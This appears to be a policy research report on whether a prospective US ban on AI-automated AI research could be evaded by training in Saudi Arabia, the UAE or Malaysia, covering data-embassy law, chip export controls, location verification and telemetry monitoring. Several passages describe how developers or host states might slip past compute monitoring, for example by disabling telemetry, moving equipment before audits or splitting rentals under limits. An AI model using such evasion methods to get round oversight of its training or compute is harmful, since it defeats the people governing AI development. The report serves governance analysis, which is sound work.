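Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law on 14 April 2025. The draft is about "data embassies", which would be data centers on Saudi soil that operate under another country's law. It mentions AI only in its title, as O'Connell points out in *KSA*, a note for the law firm Bird & Bird.

Estonia set up the first one in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. Estonia wanted copies of its government records somewhere safe in case of an invasion or a cyberattack. The Saudi draft extends the idea to private companies and to computing in general. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) sets out three versions:

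| Type of hub | Who runs it, and for whom | Whose law applies | Treaty needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, for itself | That government's | Yes |
| Extended | A company, for itself or its subscribers | The law of the country that signed the treaty | Yes |
| Virtual | A Saudi provider, for its customers | The law of an approved country where the customer is domiciled or incorporated | Not necessarily |

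According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the foreign government would also have to guarantee that an extended hub's operator obeys the relevant laws. Few governments would guarantee that for a company they didn't supervise closely.

Suppose Saudi Arabia enacted the draft, approved the United States for virtual hubs, and let xAI use one of Humain's data centers on those terms. American law would govern xAI's "customer content", which includes software and data and so presumably training code and model weights. The foreign state's authorities, in this case American ones, would also have powers of oversight, investigation and enforcement over that content, according to Al Tamimi & Company (2025). If Congress then banned a kind of training, American investigators would have a legal basis for examining xAI's files near Riyadh. The common objection to national bans, that a country's inspectors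 can't follow the work abroad, would not apply in this case.

The same draft could also help someone avoid a ban. The law that governs a virtual hub depends on where the customer is domiciled or incorporated, and a company can incorporate almost anywhere. Researchers who left California could register a company in a country without a ban. If the Saudi government had approved that country, that country's law would apply to their weights and code.

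Training restricted AI in a private hub would gain a foreign government nothing today, because Saudi law doesn't forbid the work either. The hub would matter if Saudi Arabia later banned such training, perhaps under an agreement with Washington. Only the guest country's law would govern the hub, so a government that had stayed out of the agreement could continue training there. Anyone negotiating a training ban with Riyadh would need it to cover these hubs too. American conditions on the chips would apply either way, since they don't depend on whose law governs the building.

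The Saudi government could end an arrangement to protect national interests or because of a diplomatic dispute. But Al Tamimi describes a transition period for virtual hubs, giving 120 days as an example. A 90-day training run that started on the day the government announced the termination would finish a month before that period ended. But a government determined to stop the run could probably find a reason to cut the power.

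Saudi Arabia's proposal is not yet law. The consultation closed in May 2025, and CMS still lists the proposal as a draft. It seems to have become somewhat less urgent. Computer Weekly reported in 2025 that analysts expected embassy status to help Saudi Arabia obtain American chips that it couldn't otherwise get, but Washington has since licensed chips for Humain without that status.

G42 has a similar plan in Abu Dhabi. Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026) describes an offer to store other countries' data under those countries' own laws, which would protect the data against disasters and be cheaper for countries where land and energy are expensive. According to Computer Weekly, jurisdiction would depend on agreements between governments rather than the location of the servers. India agreed in January to explore the idea with the UAE (New Kerala, *India,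 UAE to Explore 'Digital Embassies' for Sovereign Data Security*, 2026).

These offers are aimed at governments with records to protect. Such governments want their own law to apply to their data abroad, which a developer escaping a ban would want to avoid.

### What G42 and TII have promised

Some companies in the host countries have promised more than their countries' laws require. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including G42 and TII, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more, including Nvidia, joined later. Each signatory promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. The signatories also promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

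G42 published its AI safety framework on time. The framework lists two dangerous abilities, helping with biological threats and with offensive cyber operations, and sets safeguards according to how capable a model is. If G42 can't provide the safeguards a model's abilities require, it is supposed to pause further development.

No law in the three countries requires such a pause. But the framework's thresholds don't cover AI that automates AI research, which several of the American bills address. The framework is also meant for G42's own models, which are far from the frontier. OpenAI will be the main user of the new buildings in Abu Dhabi, and it follows its own safety rules there.

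In 2025 the evaluation group METR listed a dozen companies that had published a framework, and TII was not among them. MBZUAI did not sign at Seoul, and Humain did not exist then.

Nobody can enforce these promises. The Seoul text provides for no inspections or penalties, and the signatories choose their own thresholds. G42 could rewrite its framework at any time. TII is absent from METR's list and seems to have missed the deadline without any other consequence. A public promise may still influence G42, which needs American approval for its chips and has spent years trying to look reliable.

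For that reason, G42's voluntary monitoring system may be more useful than its safety framework. According to the UAE Embassy, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state, said the monitoring system was meant to give assurance that nobody uses the clusters "in ways that violate US law and UAE laws". That wording would also cover an American ban on training if Congress passed one.

### Copyright and the place of training

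Copyright is the only area in which courts have already dealt with a developer that trained its model in another country. In 2023 the photo licensing company Getty Images sued Stability AI in London for training the image generator Stable Diffusion on millions of its pictures without permission. Stability AI is British, but copyright is territorial, so British law covers copying in Britain, and the training had taken place on Amazon's servers in the United States.

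During the trial in June 2025, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had happened in the United Kingdom. The court therefore never decided whether the training would have been illegal there.

British law also forbids importing an "infringing copy" of a protected work, and Getty argued that the finished model was one. In November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed that an intangible model could count as an "article" under the law. But she found that Stable Diffusion's weights didn't store or reproduce Getty's photographs, so the model wasn't an infringing copy. Getty won only a narrow point about its trademarks, which had appeared as watermarks in some generated images. It later got permission to appeal on the question of imports.

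The result would suit a developer looking for a haven, because a company with its head office in London trained its model abroad, brought it home, and escaped liability for the training under British copyright law. But Getty has also sued the company in the United States, where the copying took place and where courts are still deciding how far fair use protects training.

A week later, a German court reached a different view of finished models. GEMA, which represents songwriters, had sued OpenAI over song lyrics, and the regional court in Munich held that a model that has memorized lyrics contains copies of them. If other courts agreed, moving training abroad would help less, since the developer could be liable wherever it kept or offered the model.

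The European Union has tried to deal with the problem by putting conditions on access to its market. The AI Act requires developers to have a copyright policy that respects publishers' decisions to opt out of data mining. According to the Act's preamble, this applies wherever the copying took place, so that no developer gains an advantage from lower standards elsewhere. The penalty can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

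The rule has two weak points. Its words about location are in a recital, which helps courts interpret the law but doesn't create duties by itself, and some lawyers doubt that a recital can extend European copyright to copying in Texas or Riyadh. The rule also only requires a suitable policy, so a photographer whose pictures a company copied in Abu Dhabi can't use it to claim damages.

The Gulf is not an obvious refuge from copyright law. The UAE doesn't recognize fair use in the American sense, only narrower exceptions such as educational use, according to *AI regulation in the UAE*, a sponsored article in Managing IP. A company that moved its training from California to Abu Dhabi could therefore have a weaker legal defense, though it is unclear whether anyone would sue it there.

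Malaysia is moving toward more protection for authors. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said in February that the new AI governance bill would address the use of copyrighted data in training (Twentytwo13's *Existing Copyright Act to be enforced alongside new AI Governance Bill* (2026)), and a deputy minister said developers would have to manage the risk of using unlicensed material (The Sun Daily's *AI governance bill mandates risk management and accountability* (2026)). Under the consultation paper, a breach of any written law counts as harm, so a model trained on pirated books might qualify as high-risk. Singapore has the most permissive copyright law in the area. Since 2021 it has allowed copying for computational analysis, including for commercial purposes, if the developer had lawful access to the material.

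### Recruitment or ordinary absence

There is some evidence that these countries are keeping their rules light to attract work that others forbid. The Saudi hub law is meant to draw foreign governments and companies to build AI infrastructure in the kingdom, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025). Morgan Lewis thinks the new Emirati authority is built "to engage with the market and not simply control it". Even Malaysia's bill includes a "sandbox" where companies could test AI without immediately facing all the rules.

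But a country can want foreign AI business without wanting work that is banned elsewhere. Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026) lists three attractions in its headline, and permissive law isn't one of them. Under the hub law, Saudi Arabia would give up some of its freedom to decide what happens in its data centers. When the regulator published it in April 2025, no American or European law banned large training runs, so there was no banned work of that kind to attract.

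Having no AI law is also normal. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), a monthly review of new rules, reports in its July issue that Australia expects legislation only in 2027. Few people would take this as a sign that Australia is trying to attract dangerous laboratories. Most governments have never had a training run in their territory large enough to worry about, so they haven't limited the size of runs. The United States hasn't limited them either, although it has had many large ones.

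The evidence therefore fits countries that have not yet regulated AI better than countries that are deliberately offering a haven, especially in Malaysia, where the government is adding rules. The UAE is harder to judge because it has had an AI minister since 2017 and could have passed an AI law by now if it had wanted one. It seems to prefer growth to regulation, as does the current American administration.

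A training run is just as legal in a country that never considered whether to allow it as in one that decided to, so the difference doesn't matter to a developer in a hurry. It matters more for a project that needs years. A government that had deliberately recruited such work would have announced it, planned for the income and expected foreign complaints. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia have done none of this for training banned elsewhere, so they could forbid it without breaking a promise.

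## How firm the American hold over chips abroad is

The host countries' laws would permit a banned training run, so American control over chips is the main thing that might prevent one. The United States can stop future chip shipments to Abu Dhabi, but it can't switch off the chips already there.

In 2025, Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argued that the American hold was strong because only the United States could supply high-end chips at scale. Washington could therefore make continued access depend on commitments from the Gulf governments. On this view, a host that sheltered forbidden work would risk its whole AI program for one customer. But the threat of losing access deters a host only if it still needs American chips, can't get comparable ones elsewhere, and believes Washington would find out and act.

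### Before and after delivery

A host would lose the most from a cutoff while most of its chips are still on order. The two finished buildings in Abu Dhabi make up 4 percent of the campus's planned five gigawatts, so if deliveries stopped now, the UAE would lose nearly all the capacity it has announced. Once the campus is full, a cutoff would deprive the country only of replacements, which still matter because Nvidia releases a better chip every year or two.

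Suppliers can also be stricter than the law. In July 2026 Nvidia halved its list of Asian buyers and examined customers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan more closely, according to Zawya's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown, FT reports*. In November, a week after BIS's rule on remote access took effect, the company halted shipments to Southeast Asia (The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026)). The rule still allowed American companies to send chips to their own data centers there, so a complete halt would go further than the rule required. A host could therefore lose its supply through Nvidia's caution, even if the US government had not decided to punish it.

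Withdrawing maintenance would work much more slowly. Without spare parts, repairs and software updates from Nvidia and the server makers, an operator would have to take parts from broken servers and live with any bugs, but the installed software would keep working. After Boeing and Airbus stopped sending parts to Russian airlines in 2022, the airlines kept most of their Western jets flying for years by stripping grounded planes and buying parts through third countries. Losing support would hardly affect a developer that needed a cluster for 90 days.

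Nvidia says its chips have no kill switches, backdoors or tracking hardware, so control after delivery depends mostly on who runs the cluster. An American court can order Microsoft to lock a user out of a cluster it runs, and an engineer near Seattle could probably do it in minutes. For a cluster run by G42, the US government has to ask the company to act. G42 will probably own the first chips at Stargate UAE.

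Even an American operator couldn't stop the local police from seizing its data center. The host government would then have to wipe the servers and rebuild the software that runs them, which might take weeks. It would also probably never receive another American chip, so seizure makes sense only for a government that has already given up on future supplies.

Congress could give Washington a way to switch off chips abroad, which it now lacks. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who once designed chips, told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted to stop chips from booting if they weren't properly licensed. He now plans a bill for the new year that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If the licences expired every few months, Washington could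 stop a cluster by not renewing them. The scheme would work best on chips designed for it, because owners of older chips could refuse to install the necessary software. It would also give every government that worries about American pressure a reason to consider Chinese chips.

### How long an installed cluster stays useful

Suppose G42 filled the two Abu Dhabi buildings with 100,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips and the United States then cut off everything, including spare parts. Cloud companies usually write off their servers over five or six years, and many machines last longer, but some chips would fail every month. In Meta's 54-day Llama 3 run on 16,384 chips, faulty chips or their memory caused about 220 interruptions. At that rate, faults would affect about 9 percent of the chips in a year. A restart clears some of these faults, so counting each one as a dead chip overstates the losses.

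The table uses that pessimistic rate and compares the cluster with the world's largest site. One column assumes the largest site's capacity keeps doubling every seven months, and the last column assumes slower growth.

| Years after the cutoff | Working chips | Operations in a 90-day run | Largest site's lead, doubling every 7 months | Largest site's lead, doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
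| 0 | 100,000 | 7.8×10²⁶ | 6 times | 6 times |
| 1 | 91,000 | 7.1×10²⁶ | 21 times | 13 times |
| 2 | 83,000 | 6.5×10²⁶ | 77 times | 28 times |
| 3 | 75,000 | 5.9×10²⁶ | 280 times | 63 times |

The 280 shouldn't be taken literally, because it would require a single site equivalent to about 50 million H100s. But even at the slower pace, a host without new chips would fall far behind the largest developers within two years, mostly from the growth of their clusters rather than wear on its own.

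A cutoff would severely hurt a host that wanted to compete with the largest American developers, but it would barely hinder one that wanted to train a single model just above the fixed limit in the Sanders–Casar bill. After five years without any spare parts, the cluster would still have about 62,000 working chips and could perform more than 10²⁵ operations in under two days. Training methods also improve, so the same chips could produce better models each year.

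A host that expected a cutoff could also stockpile chips beforehand. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) points out that G42 and other state-backed Emirati companies can now buy millions of chips. Such a stockpile would cost tens of billions of dollars and be hard to hide from Nvidia, but it would not look suspicious, because G42 has announced a campus that needs millions of chips.

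### Finding out where the chips are

Most existing checks are meant to catch smuggling. BIS can send an export control officer, such as the one stationed in the UAE, to count the servers in a data center. According to TechSpot, BIS had no information in 2025 about where exported chips were. CEPA, a Washington think tank, described the agency responsible for policing the Gulf deals as understaffed and underfunded.

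Nvidia can screen customers to learn who is buying its chips, but a buyer may have tenants it doesn't mention. Honest reports from operators and exporters can show how many chips went to which building. BIS attached reporting requirements to the licences it issued for G42 and Humain in November 2025, but Just Security says the UAE's new status freed G42 from such conditions and left the US government with less visibility in the Gulf.

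Location verification would use a chip's response time to check where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key that no other machine has, and the server measures how long the reply took. Light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, so a chip in Johor can answer a server in Singapore almost at once. If the chip were in Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometers away, the round trip would take at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster to make it seem closer.

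Engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100s (Dorsey, 2026, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*). It is accurate enough to identify the country a chip is in, which is usually all an export licence requires.

The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025), and in July 2026 the Senate's defense bill was expected to include it (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). In mid-November negotiators were still working on the text and were expected to finish it in December (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

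The industry's main lobby group called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply, though they put nothing in writing. The demonstrations on H100s support him. Nvidia seems more worried about losing sales. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the company treats fears about backdoors and about tracking as the same problem, because both could make foreign customers trust it less and buy less from it.

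The bill might be weaker than its supporters suggest. The version the committee approved in March would let the Commerce Department choose periodic audits instead of electronic checks. Rehman, who has no legal training but quotes the text at length, objects that an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move equipment beforehand, whereas nuclear inspections rely on short notice. The department would also have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement, so it might not apply until the end of 2027. The requirement would cover chips that companies export, reexport or transfer, so it would probably miss those already installed unless they changed hands.

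### Finding out what they are training

Location checks would not detect a banned training run in Abu Dhabi, because the chips would be where the licence required. Someone would have to know what the chips were being used for to catch it.

Nvidia already offers a free tool that could help, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 and has since made generally available. The owner of a cluster installs a small program that reports each chip's power use, temperature, errors and workload, along with activity on the links between chips. Nvidia says the program collects only data about the machines and can't change their settings. According to TechInformed, the tool can estimate a cluster's location from how long its data takes to reach Nvidia's servers.

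These readings could reveal a large training run fairly reliably. Training keeps thousands of chips at nearly full power for weeks, while the use of chips that answer customers' questions usually rises and falls with the customers' day, with less traffic between distant machines. An analyst could estimate the total operations from the number of busy chips and the length of the run, and that estimate might be enough to enforce a limit of 10²⁵ operations. The readings wouldn't show whether the model was meant to translate text or to design its own successor.

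The tool is also voluntary, so an operator with something to hide could leave it off or install it on only part of the cluster. It can confirm that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration, but only on Blackwell and later chips. This check would cover the GB300 systems bound for Abu Dhabi, but not the H200s that Alibaba seems to have rented in Johor.

| Means of checking | Where is the chip? | Who is using it? | What is it training? |
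|---|---|---|---|
| Visit by a BIS officer | Yes, on that day | Perhaps, from contracts | Only with access to the operator's records |
| Nvidia's customer screening | No | The buyer, but maybe not its tenants | No |
| Operator reports | Yes, if honest | Only if the form asks | Only if the form asks |
| Timed location check | Yes, roughly | No | No |
| Fleet Intelligence | Yes, roughly | No | Size of a run, but not its purpose |
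| G42's own monitoring system | Yes | Yes, as advertised | Perhaps |

G42's system comes closest to what a training ban would need, since it is supposed to track every workload. But G42 runs it, so it could be unreliable if G42 or the Emirati government broke the ban. In that case, an employee who reported the violation might be a better source than any of the tools.

### Chinese chips as an alternative

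AMD, Google and Cerebras are American too, so a host that wanted to escape Washington's control would mainly have to turn to Huawei, whose chips are much less powerful. Chris McGuire, a former US official, estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and expected them to be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, quotes him to show that China is behind.

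Huawei's confirmed exports are also very small. In September 2026 Malaysia was seriously considering its Ascend 910C chips for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million), according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). State-linked Telekom Malaysia manages the project, and choosing Huawei would make Malaysia the first foreign government known to have picked Chinese AI chips over American ones (Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*). That implies no Gulf government was known to have done so, although Huawei has a business in the UAE. Malaysia hadn't announced a decision or said how many chips it might buy (Wang, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*).

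Such a project could still matter under a low limit, because a government could afford a cluster that breaks the proposed American limit without buying any Nvidia chips. Suppose each Huawei chip did a quarter of an H100's work, the bottom of Garcia Herrero's range for a newer Huawei chip. A 90-day run of 10²⁵ operations would then need about 12,800 Huawei chips, compared with about 3,200 H100s. Malaysia's budget comes to about $38,600 per Huawei chip, more than the roughly $30,000 per chip in Megaspeed's records for H100s in finished servers. However, the budget has to pay for other things too, and the project is meant to protect national data.

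On the same assumption, matching the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi would take about a million Huawei chips. China is short of powerful chips itself, and American controls on chipmaking tools limit how many it can make. It will probably be years before Huawei can supply a foreign customer on that scale, and Beijing might not let it.

Washington has also tried to discourage buyers of Huawei's Ascend chips. In May 2025 BIS announced guidance that using them anywhere in the world violates US export controls, according to The Hill's *Trump walks ‘geopolitical tightrope’ in AI race*. BIS soon softened this to a warning about the risks. A host already sheltering work banned in the United States would have little to fear from one more violation, but its banks and its other American suppliers might worry more.

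China may impose conditions of its own. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers putting restricted models on computers abroad but not using them through an interface, and it exempts technology that is already public, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Exporting models with 2 trillion parameters or more might require permission (Chan, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, 2026). The draft also mentions designs for AI chips made of several stacked or adjoining pieces (Global Times, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026).

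China's proposed export controls apply to technology, so a finished Huawei server might not need permission. But linking thousands of chips into a cluster that can train one model is difficult, and a country like Malaysia would probably need Huawei's engineers to do it. The controls might well cover their methods. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country.

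If the draft becomes law, a host that switched from Nvidia to Huawei would need China's permission instead of America's. Beijing might welcome the chance to help a project that Washington had banned. But its commerce ministry cited the need to keep AI under human control as one reason for the new restrictions, and the two governments have been holding talks on AI safety. If they agreed on a ban, a host could not avoid it by switching to Chinese chips.

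### What the UAE got, and what it gave

The July 2026 rule that eased chip exports to the UAE suggests that security ties can outweigh conditions on technology. According to Just Security, Emirati leaders had grown frustrated with Washington by early summer, and disputes inside the Trump administration were still holding up long-promised chips. Then the UAE, a vocal supporter in the war with Iran, got nearly everything it had asked for. It appears to have made no new security commitments and offered no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia.

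If Washington gave up its conditions to reward a wartime ally, it might also overlook a forbidden training run to keep an ally. The UAE hosts American forces at Al Dhafra, and the United States would be reluctant to quarrel with it over a data center during an Iranian attack. Just Security predicts that Saudi Arabia and Israel will ask for similar treatment, so more governments could have such a claim on Washington.

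On the opposing reading, the easier terms tied the UAE more closely to the United States. Most of the companies that can now bring in chips without a licence are American. G42 must also become American to keep its approval without reapplying, a change that even Just Security concedes would give the US government more oversight. Each data centre filled with Nvidia chips also makes it more expensive to switch to Huawei later, because engineers write and tune their software for Nvidia's hardware. A Middle East Institute memo described the 2025 licences as part of a strategy of "Compute Diplomacy".

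Some evidence suggests that Gulf investors want to avoid depending on American chips. The Emirati fund MGX has put more money into a Paris data center built around the French developer Mistral, and Saudi Aramco has invested in a French quantum computing company. Just Security takes both as signs of interest in options outside the American and Chinese systems. But Nvidia is a partner in the Paris project, so the project does little to reduce that dependence.

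Events since July partly support the opposing reading. Just Security warned in August that the rule had removed the limits on Chinese customers' remote use of Emirati data centers. In November BIS restored much of that control through its rule on large Chinese customers, without needing Emirati consent.

Malaysia has less to offer as an ally, but it can still bargain. When Huawei bid to build an AI data center for the Egyptian government, Trump's team began working on a competing offer, according to Bloomberg. Malaysia's interest in Huawei's Ascend chips could prompt a similar American offer even if it never buys any. A host country might find it easier to use Huawei's chips as leverage for better terms from Nvidia than to train a leading model on them.

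So far, negotiations have focused on investment, security cooperation and Chinese access. Washington has not publicly asked any of these governments to promise to keep banned training off their territory, even in 2025, when the UAE had almost no advanced chips and badly wanted them. Washington would have less leverage to ask once the UAE's campus was full of chips.

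## Whether a banned training run could move, case by case

Suppose Congress made it a crime to train a successor to an existing AI model with AI systems doing all the research. The law would ban a method of research, so it would cover small training runs as well as large ones. To do the work abroad, a developer would need chips, power, people, model weights and methods, a willing host government, and a chip supplier that didn't object.

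People would matter less than usual under this ban, because the forbidden method replaces most of them with AI researchers. But those AI researchers and their experiments would take up chips that the training run could use. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments rather than the final training of released models. If half the chips that fit in the two finished Abu Dhabi buildings ran AI researchers and experiments for 90 days, the other half could perform about 3.9×10²⁶ operations in that time, roughly four fifths of what went into Grok 4.

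### Four developers that might try

The table assumes Washington passes the ban but leaves its chip rules as they stood in early December 2026. The delay is the time from the start of the ban to the start of training. Detection means American officials learn of the project before training ends. The figures in the last two rows are rough guesses.

| | American laboratory with a subsidiary in Abu Dhabi | State-backed Gulf developer | Chinese company renting in Malaysia | New firm of departing researchers |
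|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Room for 100,000, none running in late November | Up to 35,000 for G42, no limit for ministries | Current rentals until 17 February 2027, then about 760 H100s per provider | Has to rent |
| Power and buildings | Ready | Partly ready | Ready | Come with the rental |
| People | Its own, mostly subject to the ban | The K2-Horizon team, partly in California | Its own, in China | The founders and a few others |
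| Weights and methods | Among the best | Open weights, weaker methods | Its own | Open weights, good methods |
| Host government | Law permits it, support doubtful | Law permits it, support likely | Law permits it, support doubtful | Law permits it, support doubtful |
| Supplier's consent | No | Unlikely once it knows | Not above the limit | Unlikely once it knows |
| Likely delay | 3–6 months | 1–2 years | None until February, then 6–12 months | 1–2 years |
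| Chance of detection | 95% | 60% | 50% | 70% |

The American laboratory has nearly everything it needs, so whether it could move a banned run depends on how Congress words the ban. American sanctions offer two models. Since 2012, the sanctions on Iran have bound foreign companies that Americans own or control. Most other sanctions programs don't bind foreign subsidiaries but forbid Americans to help them with prohibited business. If a training ban applied only to work on American soil, OpenAI could have an Emirati subsidiary do the training openly within months. If the ban covered subsidiaries, hundreds of employees, the company's landlord and its auditors would all have to keep a crime secret. Sanders and Casar's penalties for circumvention suggest that lawmakers drafting a ban would think to cover subsidiaries.

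A state-backed Gulf developer wouldn't have to move, because it could do at home the training that Congress had banned Americans from doing. The main legal effect would be that it lost its American staff. (G42 might be an exception if it had become an American company by then.) The developer's weakness would be the quality of the AI systems doing its research, because it would have to rely on open-weight models. The ban would reduce this weakness, because Chinese open-weight models would keep improving while American laboratories waited. Officials would probably notice a large run from the chip deliveries and power use, but they would find it much harder to tell whether people or AI systems had designed the model.

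An American training ban wouldn't apply to the Chinese company, and Beijing has no such ban, so the company would go to Malaysia for the chips, as Chinese companies did before. After the February deadline, it could still rent clusters below the size limit from several unrelated providers. Its researchers could run thousands of small experiments on those clusters without any single provider seeing anything unusual, then do the final training in China.

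Departing researchers could probably raise the money for a banned run. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence, in June, and had raised $1 billion by September, when it had about ten employees. A run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 6.9 million hours of H100 time, which would cost about $17 million at $2.50 an hour, a common price in 2025. A run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $860 million. But Sutskever's investors were backing legal work, and a ban would scare off many of them.

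The new firm's bigger problem would be its researchers' nationality. In October 2022 BIS required Americans to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China. Within days the Dutch equipment maker ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers there, and American engineers stepped back from Chinese chip companies. A training ban could bind American researchers abroad in the same way. But many researchers at American laboratories are foreigners, who could leave American jurisdiction by leaving the country. They couldn't lawfully take their employer's model weights with them, but they would remember its methods.

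### Bans by Europe, America, or America and China

Who passes the ban changes the results a good deal.

| Who bans the work | American laboratory | Gulf state developer | Chinese company | New firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU alone | Continues at home | Continues | Continues in China | Sets up in the United States |
| US alone, chip rules unchanged | Moves if the ban omits subsidiaries | Can try | Continues in China, with some help from Malaysia | Can try if it finds a provider |
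| US alone, with the ban as a condition of chip supply | Blocked | Perhaps one run on installed chips | Continues in China | Mostly blocked |
| US and China, both with supply conditions | Blocked | Perhaps one run on installed chips | Blocked, except for secret work | Mostly blocked |

If the EU alone banned the work, hardly any developers would need to move to the Gulf. American laboratories already train outside Europe, and a French developer could move to Texas, where it would find more chips and engineers than in Abu Dhabi. The EU could ban sales of models made in the forbidden way, which would matter to a company with European customers but much less to one that kept its successor model for its own research.

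Europe has some control over the chip supply through ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. But Taiwanese factories already own many of these machines, so withholding new ones would take years to have much effect. It would also reduce the supply of chips for everyone, including countries that had joined the ban.

A ban by the United States alone would leave China's developers free to continue. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up with the American frontier in about six months. If China stopped too, but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expect the next closest developer to take a couple of years to catch up. Both estimates concern rivals working at home, so they would hold even if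 no laboratory moved. K2-Horizon makes the UAE a possible home for that next developer, though training the flagship model took only about a two-hundredth of the computing used for Grok 4.

A joint US-Chinese ban isn't close. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to the news aggregator BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant.

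The summit's only specific commitment concerned weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this would work. The agreement doesn't restrict what anyone may train, and the United States had tightened its chip rules against Chinese customers just before the summit.

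### When the chip supplier joins the ban

A Gulf host's position depends most on whether an American ban makes compliance a condition of chip supply or leaves the chip rules alone. An ordinary criminal law can reach the American laboratory and the American founders of a new firm, but not an Emirati ministry or a foreign researcher in Abu Dhabi. A supply condition can affect the ministry and the researcher too, because the ministry wants next year's chips and the researcher has to rent computing power from someone who also wants them.

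A rough calculation shows how strong this pressure could be. A developer renting 100,000 chips for 90 days at $5 an hour would pay about $1.1 billion. The UAE still has 4,800 megawatts of its campus to build, which would cost about $144 billion at the price of the first gigawatt. If the owners expected to make a profit of a tenth of that, and the United States had a 60 percent chance of detecting the run and cutting off the chips, the expected loss would be:

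0.6 × 0.1 × $144 billion ≈ $8.6 billion

The rent covers about an eighth of this loss. The profit margin is an assumption, but even at 2 percent the expected loss would exceed the rent, so a host interested only in money would refuse the developer. Without a supply condition, the host would risk much less and might accept. A government that wanted the successor model for itself could value it at far more than $8.6 billion, so the state-backed developer is the hardest of the four to deter.

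The United States would also have to be willing to carry out the threat. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Arab News' *Oil to algorithms* that Washington could withdraw or limit licences, but that Gulf states could respond by freezing payments, returning to Chinese suppliers or trying to seize the chips. A payment freeze would hurt American companies immediately, sooner than the loss of future chips would hurt the Gulf. Returning to Chinese suppliers would be useless if China had joined the ban and put the same condition on Huawei's exports.

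The condition would also need to be in place before a state developer had enough chips for one large run. A condition against "AI systems doing all the research" would be hard to check from outside, so BIS would probably have to limit the size of runs or require operators to open their records.

### Whether pressure sends computing abroad

Some commentators already think hostility to data centers in the United States will benefit the Gulf. Many American communities have turned against data centers over electricity prices and other burdens, and Democrats who promised to restrain the industry did well in the November midterms. In *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, the Arab Gulf States Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that Silicon Valley companies were exploring moving some of their computing demand abroad and that Saudi Arabia and the UAE were trying to attract it.

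President Trump made that move look riskier on 20 November, when he threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers in other countries, according to *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026). Speaking at a White House news conference, he also said he wouldn't allow a proposed data center in Finland. He didn't say how the tax would work, which companies would pay it or when it would start, and he admitted he hadn't yet told his own officials.

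Trump himself objects to building data centers abroad. *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (Daly and Cooper, 2026) reports that he said "We want them to build it here" and urged American towns to accept data centers and make the developers pay. *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies* (Rainey, 2026) adds that he wants the most advanced AI to remain in American hands. These positions are hard to reconcile with his administration's July rule, which made it easier for eight American companies to send chips to the UAE.

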